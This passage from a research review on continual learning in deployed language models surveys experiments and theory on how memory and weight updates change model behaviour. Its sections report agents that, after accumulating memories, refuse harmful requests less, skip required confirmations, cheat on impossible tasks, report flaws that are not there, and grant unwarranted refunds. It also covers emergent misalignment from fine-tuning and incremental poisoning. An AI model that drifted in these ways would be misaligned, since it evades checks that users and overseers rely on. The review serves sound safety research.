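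A 7-billion-parameter model answered 32.7% of such questions correctly before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Training it on implications it had written itself, along with the passage, raised this to 39.7%. Two rounds of reinforcement learning raised it to 47.0%, about the same as with implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1. But when Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits one after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that tests each self-edit for forgetting before accepting it. SEAL also needs questions with known answers, which a deployed assistant often won't have.

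### Eight methods under one protocol

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, is the broadest comparison of these approaches. It distinguishes change in space, when a model is given a new kind of task, from change in time, when the task stays the same but the world changes. In the main experiments, eight methods start from the same open model, Qwen3-8B, and go through the same stages in the same order.

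| Method | What it changes | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | System prompt | Rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score best |
| ACE | Playbook of notes | Adds, keeps or drops entries |
| SFT | All weights | Imitates correct answers |
| SDFT | All weights | Learns the new stage while staying close to its previous version |
| GRPO | All weights | Reinforces answers that beat its other answers to the same question |
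| SDPO | All weights | Learns to prefer its better answers to its worse ones |
| Cartridges | An added memory cache | Compresses documents into the cache |
| In-place TTT | Some weights, temporarily | Adjusts them for each input, then resets them |

After every stage, the researchers test the model on all the stages. Let a(k, j) again be the score on stage j after training on stage k, and let K be the last stage. Backward transfer is the average of a(K, k) − a(k, k), which is negative when the model forgets. Forward transfer is the average of a(k − 1, k) − a(0, k), which measures how much training on earlier stages helps with a stage the model hasn't reached.

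For change in space, the stages were tool use, finance and biology. GEPA's finance score rose by almost 40% during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three. GEPA's loss differs from forgetting in the weights because the weights never changed, so anyone who had kept the finance prompt could restore the score at once.

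One test of change over time used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24 in the last period, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, which distils knowledge from the model's previous version, learned few of the changes, and its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts, with a best gain of 6.2.

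An appendix weakens these results considerably. Many of the "changed facts" differed only in formatting. When the researchers removed those and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT no longer damaged the unchanged facts, though it still didn't learn the new ones. Only GRPO and SDPO did better on the changed facts than the untrained model, both reaching about 0.22 in the last period. The paper also classifies SDPO as a distillation method, so only SDFT's results support the claim that distillation makes new facts harder to learn.

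In another test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Training with GRPO made it worse on both past and future years. GRPO compares eight answers to the same question and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose two answers predict a fall, six predict a rise, and the price falls because of unrelated news. The two lucky answers get +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58, so training reinforces whatever reasoning the lucky answers contained.

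SDFT did best here, and its accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. But by the end only one future year was left, with 50 reports, and flipping a coin would get at least 31 of 50 right about 6% of the time. Most of the test sets were this small, and a score near 50% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points. The researchers warn against treating the results as a definitive ranking. Their broader conclusion, that different kinds of change need different kinds of update, is plausible and agrees with Engram's results on training models to use notes.

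### How agents with frozen weights drift

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave a coding agent three rounds of ordinary software tasks and had it summarise its strategies. They then put the summaries in its context and asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused far less often than before, although nothing in the tasks had encouraged harm.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that agents built on all seven models they tested carried out harmful tasks more often after storing experience from harmless web and household tasks. When the researchers replaced the stored experience with equally long instructions, GPT-4o's rate of harmful web actions was 38%, almost the same as its original 37%, so longer prompts weren't the cause. The stored experience described how to get things done but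 gave little guidance on when to stop. In some cases it only helped the agent format its output correctly, so part of the rise in harmful actions came from greater competence.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined preferences instead of procedures. The researchers stored traits such as impatience or thrift in an agent's memory and tested whether these distorted the settings it chose when using tools for unrelated work.

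*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiments. In one, Claude models did minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, while a user told them to stop asking for confirmation. The models wrote notes, and new sessions with those notes faced simulated high-stakes decisions, including large payments. In another, the models repaired outdated software tests, which was appropriate, and later worked on programming tasks they could pass only by cheating.

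| Experiment | What the score counts | Without these memories | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Harmful web tasks carried out | 37% | 50% |
| Dabas and colleagues, eight models | Distorted tool settings | 5–12% | 38–83% |
| Liang and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 | Risky actions without a required check | under 1% | 66–81% |
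| Liang and colleagues, Opus 4.8 | Cheating on impossible tasks | 29% | 74% |

These figures come from tests designed to expose problems, so they don't estimate how often deployed agents misbehave. The fall in refusals also overstates the harm, because the coding agent's refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points while its rate of successful harmful output rose by 20. Some newer models are less affected in some ways. Fable 5's cheating rate barely changed, from 18% to 19%. But after writing notes about users who had suffered from uncritical feedback, Fable 5 reported nonexistent flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without the notes.

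Liang and colleagues separate the problem into writing notes and reading them. Suppose skipping confirmation is right for one task in ten. If an agent follows its notes exactly, a note that says when to skip confirmation does no harm, but one that omits the condition leads the agent to skip it wrongly on the other nine. Better notes would not completely fix the problem. Even when given the original transcripts, which kept the full context, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in 10–60% of cases.

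### What happens as memories build up

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how the risk grows as memory accumulates, which a before-and-after comparison doesn't show. They used a method close to checkpoint analysis. They built up an office assistant's memory from a long stream of messages, took a read-only snapshot every 200 interactions, and gave each snapshot the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if the assistant behaved safely without memory and the unsafe content came from what it had stored. Keeping the requests fixed matters because the messages can change over time. On a real mailbox from Enron, which was then heading for collapse, even an assistant without memory committed more violations as the emails became more sensitive.

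Violations usually rose with the amount of stored history. In two simulated offices, memory systems that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of 30–50%, while one that kept only recent material mostly stayed at 10–20%. The researchers had picked requests that caused trouble in a pilot, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves. The increase mostly remained when they shuffled the messages, so the content of the memory mattered more than its order.

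Drift can also be sudden. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent behaved safely until round 60, then began giving refunds it shouldn't have. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. When the same researchers had models train on data they generated themselves, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. This contrast is weak evidence that memory fails suddenly and weights fail slowly, because the sudden collapse comes from one simulation with ten test questions. Zhao and colleagues saw a quick rise in harmful actions followed by a plateau, with no recovery.

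### Reading, undoing, bounding and copying a change

| | Text memory | Adapter | Full weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read** | Yes, but its effects are hard to predict | Only with interpretability tools | Only with interpretability tools |
| **Undo** | Delete or restore the text | Remove the adapter | Restore a saved checkpoint |
| **Bound** | Limits on length, not on effect | Limited directions, not size | No limit unless the developer adds one |
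| **Copy** | Easily, even to other models | Easily, to copies of the same base model | By copying the weights |

People can read a memory note to find a false fact or a private detail, but they can still misjudge how it will affect the model's actions. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, a model judge rated 93% of 599 permission notes as broader than the user's instruction, but these ratings did not consistently predict unsafe actions. People can't read an adapter or a full weight update in the same way, so they have to rely on tools such as probes, which may stop working after an update.

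**Undoing.** Deleting the stored memories restores the original system completely. In one experiment by Shao and colleagues, seven leading models behaved unsafely when given hand-written memories, and none did without them. Deletion also removes anything useful in the memories, so developers would prefer to repair them. When the same researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules, its refusal rate recovered only from 54.4% to 66.9%. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals reduced harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

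Repairing weights was no easier. Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model extra safety training, which raised its safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original model's score. A developer can easily remove an adapter while it is separate from the model's weights. After a full update, or after many adapters have been merged into the weights, the developer needs a saved checkpoint to undo the changes, and returning to it loses everything the model has learned since.

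**Bounding.** *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on learning agents, calls updates unbounded if they can take a system arbitrarily far from the version that testers examined. The context window limits how much text a model can use at once, but one short note was enough to change Sonnet 4.6's behaviour in most cases. An adapter's rank is also a weak limit, because a large change in a single direction could disable refusals. If a developer merges a new rank-32 adapter into a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix every night, the combined change can cover every direction after 128 nights, since 128 × 32 = 4,096. Developers can explicitly limit weight updates, and some methods come with proofs.

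**Copying.** The same text can influence many models, as the hand-written memories did, but an adapter normally works only with the base model it was trained on. Separate weights for each user are also expensive to run. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that providers save computing by processing many users' requests together through shared weights, which is harder when each user has different weights.

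### Which findings about training apply

The research on loss curves, plasticity and curvature describes gradient descent, so in principle all of it applies to full weight updates. But the plasticity experiments ran for hundreds of billions of tokens, while a nightly update might use a few thousand corrections.

Much of this research applies to adapters too. They have a loss curve and a learning rate, and they can cause forgetting, as in SEAL, or disrupt probes, as Duan found. It is less certain whether they cause loss of plasticity. If a system discards each adapter and trains the next from the original model, the base model's ability to learn can't decline. A system that merges its adapters keeps changing the base model, whose ability to learn might eventually decline as it does in fully trained networks.

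Text memory is updated without gradient descent, so writing a note can't damage abilities stored in the weights. Text memory can still drift because of how the system writes, summarises and retrieves text. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summaries can exaggerate a preference. For example, "likes short answers" might become "wants only short answers" and then "never explain anything". Each change looks minor, but the last version would make the assistant ignore a request for an explanation.

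Old memories can also become wrong when the world changes. In *GLOVE* (2026), an agent that relied on stored experience completed 85% of tasks in a simulated shop, but none after the researchers altered the shop. The agent failed because it relied on outdated memories, not because of catastrophic forgetting, and the remedy was to check those memories against the new environment.

Behavioural tests work for all three kinds of learning, because they depend only on what the system does. Developers can run them on snapshots of a memory store just as they do on checkpoints. Cartridges is a borderline case, since it leaves the model's weights fixed but uses gradient descent to train the memory cache. Research on training and experiments on stored memory are both relevant to such a system.

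### Whether text memory is the safer choice

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* generally favours text memory, partly because a filter can check what an agent has kept as well as what it has seen. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines retrieved memories before the agent answers. It caught 97–98% of the violations in their two simulated offices, although its other scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false. After an alarm, a developer could remove the suspect memories or have the agent answer without any memories. For weights, the essay suggests withholding an update until a monitor has approved the output that the model would learn from. Because this check happens before the update, it can't show what the model learned.

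The essay also describes one way text could be more dangerous than weights. If everything an agent has learned is in ordinary files, the agent could copy them and start new agents with the same habits, without stealing any weights. For learning agents of every kind, months of memory are hard to reproduce in a test before release. A tester can generate a store of the right size, but it's much harder to imitate one in which each entry grew out of real work and affected the next. The essay expresses cautious optimism that tests without realistic memories will be good enough for text-based learning if the updates are sufficiently bounded. The experiments on stored notes give some reason for doubt, since Sonnet 4.6 almost never skipped a required check until it had the notes.

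Easy copying is partly an advantage, because a tester can copy a real memory store and run it in isolation. If customers agreed to share their data, testers could run realistic tests on systems already in use. This would not help before release, when no such store exists, and results for one customer might not hold for another. If CodeBot had a thousand customers with separate memories, its developer would have a thousand systems to test, all running on the same frozen model.

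## What theory says when a model shapes its own future data

An assistant that learns from its users also affects the data they give it next. Theory gives exact conditions under which this feedback stabilizes, but deep networks don't meet them. Theory also describes two ways a learning system could become impossible to forecast. Researchers have found both in loops built from language models with frozen weights, but that doesn't show they occur in a model that learns from its users.

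### Feedback and ordinary distribution shift

When a new version of a programming library comes out, programmers ask different questions regardless of what CodeBot does, and its developer can catch up by training on the new questions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studied shifts that the model itself causes. In one example, a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The new data then seem to confirm the prediction, and retraining on them could raise the predicted risk further.

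Ordinary learning theory assumes one distribution of data, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results when people use the model with parameters θ. They assume that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when the developer releases it. That is doubtful for an assistant, because programmers who have spent a year with CodeBot won't react to the January version as they did in January. Some later work drops this assumption, and the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes methods that still converge when the response depends on the past.

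### When retraining settles down

The simplest response to feedback is to keep retraining on whatever data the current model produces:

θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ_t)

A model is stable if retraining on its own data gives the same model back. Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three constants:

- **ε, the sensitivity of the data.** If two models differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The distance between two distributions is the least average amount by which one would have to move the examples to turn one into the other.
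- **β, the smoothness of the loss.** This limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
- **γ, the strong convexity of the loss.** This is the loss's minimum curvature. It has to be above zero everywhere, so that the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

Changing the model shifts the data by at most ε times the size of the change. That shift changes the slope of the loss by at most β times as much, and the curvature γ limits how far the lowest point then moves. Perdomo and colleagues proved that one round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is below 1, and repeated retraining leads to the same stable model from every starting point.

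Suppose θ is the number of comment lines that CodeBot adds to each function, and CodeBot trains on the code that programmers finally save. Left alone, they would write one line, but they keep or add another ε lines for each line CodeBot writes. The average in the saved code is then 1 + εθ. With the loss ½(z − θ)², where z is the number of lines in a saved function, β and γ are both 1. Retraining sets θ to the average that the previous version produced:

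| Rounds of retraining | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 4 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 10 | 25.96 |

With ε = 0.5, the number of lines approaches 2, which is stable because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With ε = 1.2, the number grows without limit. The equation θ = 1 + 1.2θ has the solution −5, but CodeBot can't write −5 lines, and retraining moves away from that value anyway.

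*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) uses the same rule for the data and also covers small gradient steps in place of full retraining. With ε = 1.2 and a step size of 0.1, the distance from −5 grows by 2% a round instead of 20%, so small steps slow the growth but don't stop it. Cursor's updates to Composer are closer to small gradient steps than to full retraining.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to settle if any one of these conditions is missing. Suppose the outcome is 1 when θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining from θ = 0 then gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. Jumps like this occur when people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. In data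 from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold.

Retraining may converge to a bad model. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest possible loss on its own data.

The model with the lowest loss is not always the one whose predictions are closest to the true probabilities. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose chance of heads moves towards whatever the model predicts. With one choice of constants, the stable model correctly predicts a 75% chance of heads. The model with the lowest loss predicts 83% when the true chance is 77%, because predicting too high makes heads more likely and the coin easier to predict.

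### Which conditions deep networks break

The loss of a deep network is not strongly convex. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs, so the loss can reach its lowest value at more than one setting of the weights. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum. This removes the guarantee, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), but it doesn't prove that retraining a network will fail. The value of ε for a deployed assistant also seems to be unknown.

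Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by comparing models by their predictions instead of their weights. Users react to what a model outputs, and common losses are strongly convex in the outputs even when they are not in the weights. In this version, retraining converges if

√(Cε)·M/γ < 1

Here ε and γ refer to predictions, M is the steepest slope of the loss, and C limits how much rarer the model can make any input. If the set of functions the network can represent is not convex, retraining reaches only a small neighbourhood of a stable model. The result also needs a stricter limit on users' reactions, under which the model can make existing kinds of data more or less common but can't create new kinds. An assistant that taught its users a technique they had never tried would break that condition.

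*Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (2024) still focuses on weights but has a weaker goal, which is to find weights where the average gradient on the model's own data is close to zero. Further training then barely changes the weights on average, although a much better model for the same data may exist.

When users react strongly enough that εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model becomes hard by any method, not just by retraining. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no fast method is known. The result holds even for a squared loss and data that respond linearly, but only when the model has many parameters.

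A developer could try to force convergence by penalising large values of θ, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful solutions. In the comment example with ε = 1.2, adding a penalty of 0.25θ² makes retraining converge to 3.33 lines. At that point programmers save an average of 5 lines, so the model is still wrong, and further retraining won't correct it.

Farina and Perdomo allow for strong and even abrupt reactions by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. Their result uses regret, which is how much worse a series of models did than the best fixed model would have done on the same data. If the average regret shrinks towards zero, a random mixture of all the models so far becomes stable, however users respond. In the cutoff example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest gives predictions of 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on. These approach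 ½, as does the average outcome.

The guarantee for gradient descent requires a convex loss, so it still doesn't cover deep networks. A developer would also have to keep many old versions in service and test each one.

In a follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the older limits on users' reactions "patently false in practice". Their method, which also assumes a convex loss, needs roughly d·log(1/δ) releases, where d is the number of parameters and δ is the allowed error. That could suit a credit model with 20 parameters, but a language model with billions of parameters would need billions of releases.

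### Training on a model's own output

Feedback is most direct when a model's output becomes the training data for the next model, with no user in between. In the one-number example, the average of the data would be θ. Every value would be stable, so nothing would correct a chance error, and errors would add up from one generation to the next.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting decline "model collapse". Rare events disappear first. If a pattern has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 examples misses it 37% of the time, and in those cases a model that fits the sample exactly will never produce it.

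They also proved that repeatedly fitting a bell curve to a sample and drawing the next sample from that curve shrinks the variance to zero with probability 1 as the number of generations grows. With 100 examples per generation, the typical variance halves about every 70 generations, and with 10,000 examples, about every 7,000.

The language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The model then predicted a continuation for every 64-token block, and the next generation trained on those continuations. The model trained on real text had a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 34. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points over nine generations, and one sample ended in a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original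 text, performance declined only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers rarely throw their old data away. For a linear model with d inputs, T new examples per generation and noise of variance σ², the error after n generations is

replacing the data: c·n

keeping all the data: c·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

where c = σ²d/(T − d − 1) is the error of the first model. If all data are kept, the nth generation makes up only 1/n of the total, so its noise adds only 1/n² to the squared error. After 100 generations, replacing the data gives 100 times the original error. Keeping everything gives 1.63 times, and the ratio can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64.

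Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this by training language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, starting a new model for each generation. The loss rose when they replaced the old stories with generated ones, and stayed level or fell when they added the generated stories to the old ones. When they used an equally large dataset made only of generated stories, the loss still rose, though more slowly, so the larger dataset was not the main reason for the difference. With an image model, however, the error rose slowly even when they kept all the data.

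The one-number model suggests why a little real data helps so much. If a share r of each generation's data is fresh and real, the data follow the model with ε = 1 − r, which is below 1. With r at 10%, the squared error levels off at about five times that of one generation instead of growing without limit.

Later work is less reassuring than the claim that keeping the old data prevents collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that models trained on accumulated data can be worse than a model trained on real data alone, which fits the 64% in the formula. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also warns that a small share can be enough.

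These results conflict less than they seem to, because "collapse" has several meanings. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without limit, while the 0.1% result concerns error that stops falling as a developer adds data. Both results can hold for the same model. The proposed remedies are also largely the same. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) likewise lists keeping historical data and regularly adding real data.

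None of these experiments closely resembles an assistant that learns from use. Programmers reject or correct much of what CodeBot writes, which adds information the model didn't have. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left this human filtering to future work. Filtering could also do harm if programmers tend to reject correct but unfamiliar code. OpenAI's goblins are closer to another problem that Gerstgrasser and colleagues list under the same name, in which each generation amplifies the quirks of the last.

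### Two obstacles to forecasting

A developer who can't guarantee that updates will settle might still forecast where they lead, for instance by running copies of the system in a test environment. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose this but describe two properties that could make it fail.

**Sensitivity to small differences.** Take a number between 0 and 1, double it and drop any whole part. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. If a copy starts one millionth higher, the gap doubles at each step, and after 19 steps it covers half the range. More generally, a small gap d₀ grows as

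d_t = d₀·e^(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, here ln 2, or about 0.69. A system that stays within bounds but has a positive exponent is chaotic. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps. If CodeBot behaved like this, a test copy with almost the same history as a customer's copy would soon be no guide to it.

**Several attractors.** An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby paths approach. Consider the rule

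x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t − 0.5x_t³

Starting points between 0 and 1 lead towards 1, and those between −1 and 0 lead towards −1, so a million tests from positive numbers would never reveal the attractor at −1. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the example of a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each stored pattern attracts the states that resemble it. A learning assistant might have one attractor where it refuses dangerous requests and another where it rarely refuses anything. Users who reward compliance would make the second attractor harder to leave.

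A system can have either property without the other. Randomness doesn't necessarily remove them. Random systems can also have positive Lyapunov exponents, though noise can push a system out of a shallow attractor.

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that one pair of diverging paths is enough to show chaos, and one path that ends somewhere new is enough to show another attractor, but that no finite number of tests can rule out either.

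The claim about a single pair is slightly too strong. Under the rule with two attractors, starting points of 0.000001 and −0.000001 end up 2 apart because they are on opposite sides of a boundary, although the system isn't chaotic. To show chaos, the separation has to stay exponential on average along a path, not just near a boundary.

Tests can also show more than the argument suggests. If 1,000 randomly chosen histories all end well, a developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar histories end badly. That estimate doesn't cover histories that an attacker chooses deliberately, or those of customers who differ from the simulated ones.

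Only a proof about the whole system can rule out both chaos and several attractors. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues does this when εβ/γ is below 1, because every gap between paths then shrinks and all paths converge. No such proof exists for language models that learn from use, but the case for chaos or several attractors in them also rests on analogy. Pacchiardi and colleagues call both only "plausible" for these models, citing their complicated update rules and the many local minima of their loss.

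### What researchers have measured in language models

Chaos is hard to measure in ordinary text because tokens are discrete, so the output can't change by a tiny amount. *Chaos in reason* (2026) made small changes to models' internal states while they reasoned step by step. The original and altered runs usually chose the same tokens at first, and the gap between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed and the gap jumped. This shows that the models are highly sensitive to small changes, but the jumps prevented a reliable estimate of the Lyapunov exponent.

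In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) removed the discrete choice of a next token. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one more input. The program then averages the numerical representations of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and replaces that input with the average. The text never gets longer, and the weights never change.

Jones ran this loop on Qwen, OLMo and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Depending on the temperature and a steering vector, the loop either repeated itself or behaved chaotically, with positive exponents measured over finite runs. In one detailed map of settings for the smallest Qwen model, 30% of the settings met the test for chaos. Jones also proved that at one setting the loop has two separate attractors, a two-step cycle and a three-step cycle.

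Both obstacles therefore exist in a loop built from a real language model. Changing only how the computer grouped its requests altered the text of 173 out of 192 chaotic loops, compared with 7 out of 192 periodic ones. But the loop involves no learning, and Jones stresses that it differs from ordinary text generation.

Attractors also appear in ordinary text. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) had models paraphrase a passage 15 times, each time starting from the previous version. The models settled into short cycles of wordings instead of continuing to produce new ones, and switching prompts or models along the way disturbed the cycles only slightly.

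Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on weight updates in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a network partway through training, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two networks towards different solutions. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable. However, longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning, much as in the work on overtraining.

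The distance between the two sets of weights did not grow exponentially, so the sensitivity lacked the usual sign of chaos. This is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to forecast nightly updates to a pretrained model. But Kwok and colleagues deliberately gave both networks identical data, whereas two slightly different copies of CodeBot would soon learn from different data.

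## Whether learning in deployment is only more fine-tuning

When two copies of CodeBot learn from different customers and drift apart, each is a pretrained model going through more fine-tuning, which researchers have studied for years. Their findings cover the individual weight updates, where only the pace is new, but extend to the whole system only if the developer still controls the data, the testing and the order of training. The developers of some systems that learn from users have already given up that control.

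### The deflationary view

The argument that learning in deployment is "only fine-tuning" starts with the fact that a nightly update to CodeBot would use the same kind of gradient step as its developer used before release. If the developer trained a copy of the January model in a laboratory on the same examples, in the same order and with the same settings, the copy would end up with the same weights as the deployed CodeBot, apart from rounding. Any finding about how a certain kind of data affects a model should therefore hold both in the laboratory and in deployment.

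Developers don't freeze their models permanently, either. In the ordinary cycle, as Barez describes it for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the developer collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it, releases it and starts again. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and Cursor's five-hour loop has the same stages. On this view, Composer is also a frozen model, with each version staying fixed for five hours.

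Even critics expect something like this. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies might keep their freely learning agents mostly in-house and release snapshots as often as they can test them thoroughly. To customers, this would look much like today's releases.

Learning in deployment is equivalent in practice to more fine-tuning only if the developer chooses the training data, tests every version before people use it, makes a limited number of updates, and does the safety training last.

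### Data that the developer chose

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when a developer has picked and checked the data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instruction-following examples and then sent the models harmful requests. The share of harmful replies rose from about 6% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to 16% for Llama.

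A small amount of training can erode a model's safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments on the same two models in which refusals fell sharply within five gradient steps, and in which 100 carefully filtered, harmless examples were enough. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity detectors can remove harmful text but do not catch the harmless examples that erode safety, so filters are a weak defence.

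Fine-tuning on narrow data can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original model almost never answered like this. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security, so the model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as about code.

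A CodeBot that learned from accepted suggestions could collect similar examples, since programmers sometimes accept code with a flaw they haven't noticed. But they would be a small share of the total. In Kaplan's 2026 experiments with medical advice, models drifted much less when a quarter of the training answers were harmful than when all of them were, although reasoning before answering hid some of the drift. A few bad suggestions among thousands of good ones would probably cause little drift in one round, though Kaplan tested only two small models.

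So developers have imperfect control over what a model learns from data they chose. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of six essays, makes the opposing case that they have much less control in deployment. Its third essay, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, argues that a learning agent could do most of its training on the job. Before release, a developer can remove exercises that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. On the job, the agent is trained to do well at whatever task it has. The essay compares this with how jobs change people. Those who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation.

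*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training personal agents while people use them. In one experiment, a language model played a student who used the agent for homework from a set of school mathematics problems and didn't want to appear to rely on AI. The student asked for a revision whenever a reply had bold text, numbered lists or a boxed final answer. A judge model scored each reply from the student's reaction and, where it could, turned the reaction into a hint about what to change. The training program updated the agent's weights after every 16 samples.

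The student's first message in each session didn't mention this preference, so the first reply showed whether the agent had learned it. The agent needed about 12 sessions on average to satisfy the student at the first attempt three times in a row. The same model was also learning from a simulated teaching assistant who graded the homework and a teacher who commented on it. When it trained for the student alone, it needed about 19.

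This small experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model measured how quickly the agent adapted, but not whether it became more willing to help people cheat in other ways. It is a useful example because the reward worked as intended. Composer's broken tool calls exploited a flaw in the reward, which Cursor could fix. In this experiment, the agent learned exactly what the user wanted, although the teacher would have objected, and a toxicity filter would have found nothing to remove.

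Developers still have some influence over what a deployed system learns, because they design the reward and decide which sessions to use. Malicious users make that learning harder to control. A filter can examine a customer's whole fine-tuning dataset at once, but the essay points out that someone could feed a learning agent harmful material one piece at a time, with no single piece looking suspicious. Wang and colleagues also warn that misleading corrections could poison a model that trains on them directly.

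### How much forgetting depends on the training method

Qi, Zeng and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. Systems that learn from users' reactions often use reinforcement learning, which may do less damage. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with the same prompts for both. To make the comparison fair, they trained dozens of versions with different settings and looked at the best combinations of new and old skill each method could reach.

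With reinforcement learning, scores on six older benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised training reached similar scores on the new skill only by losing old abilities. The loss was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop in the older scores. Reinforcement learning also had the advantage in a robot model that learned to pick up a can.

Their explanation uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If π₀ is the original model and π the trained one, then for a given question

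KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y)·ln(π₀(y)/π(y))

where the sum covers all possible answers y. Take an invented question with two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C:

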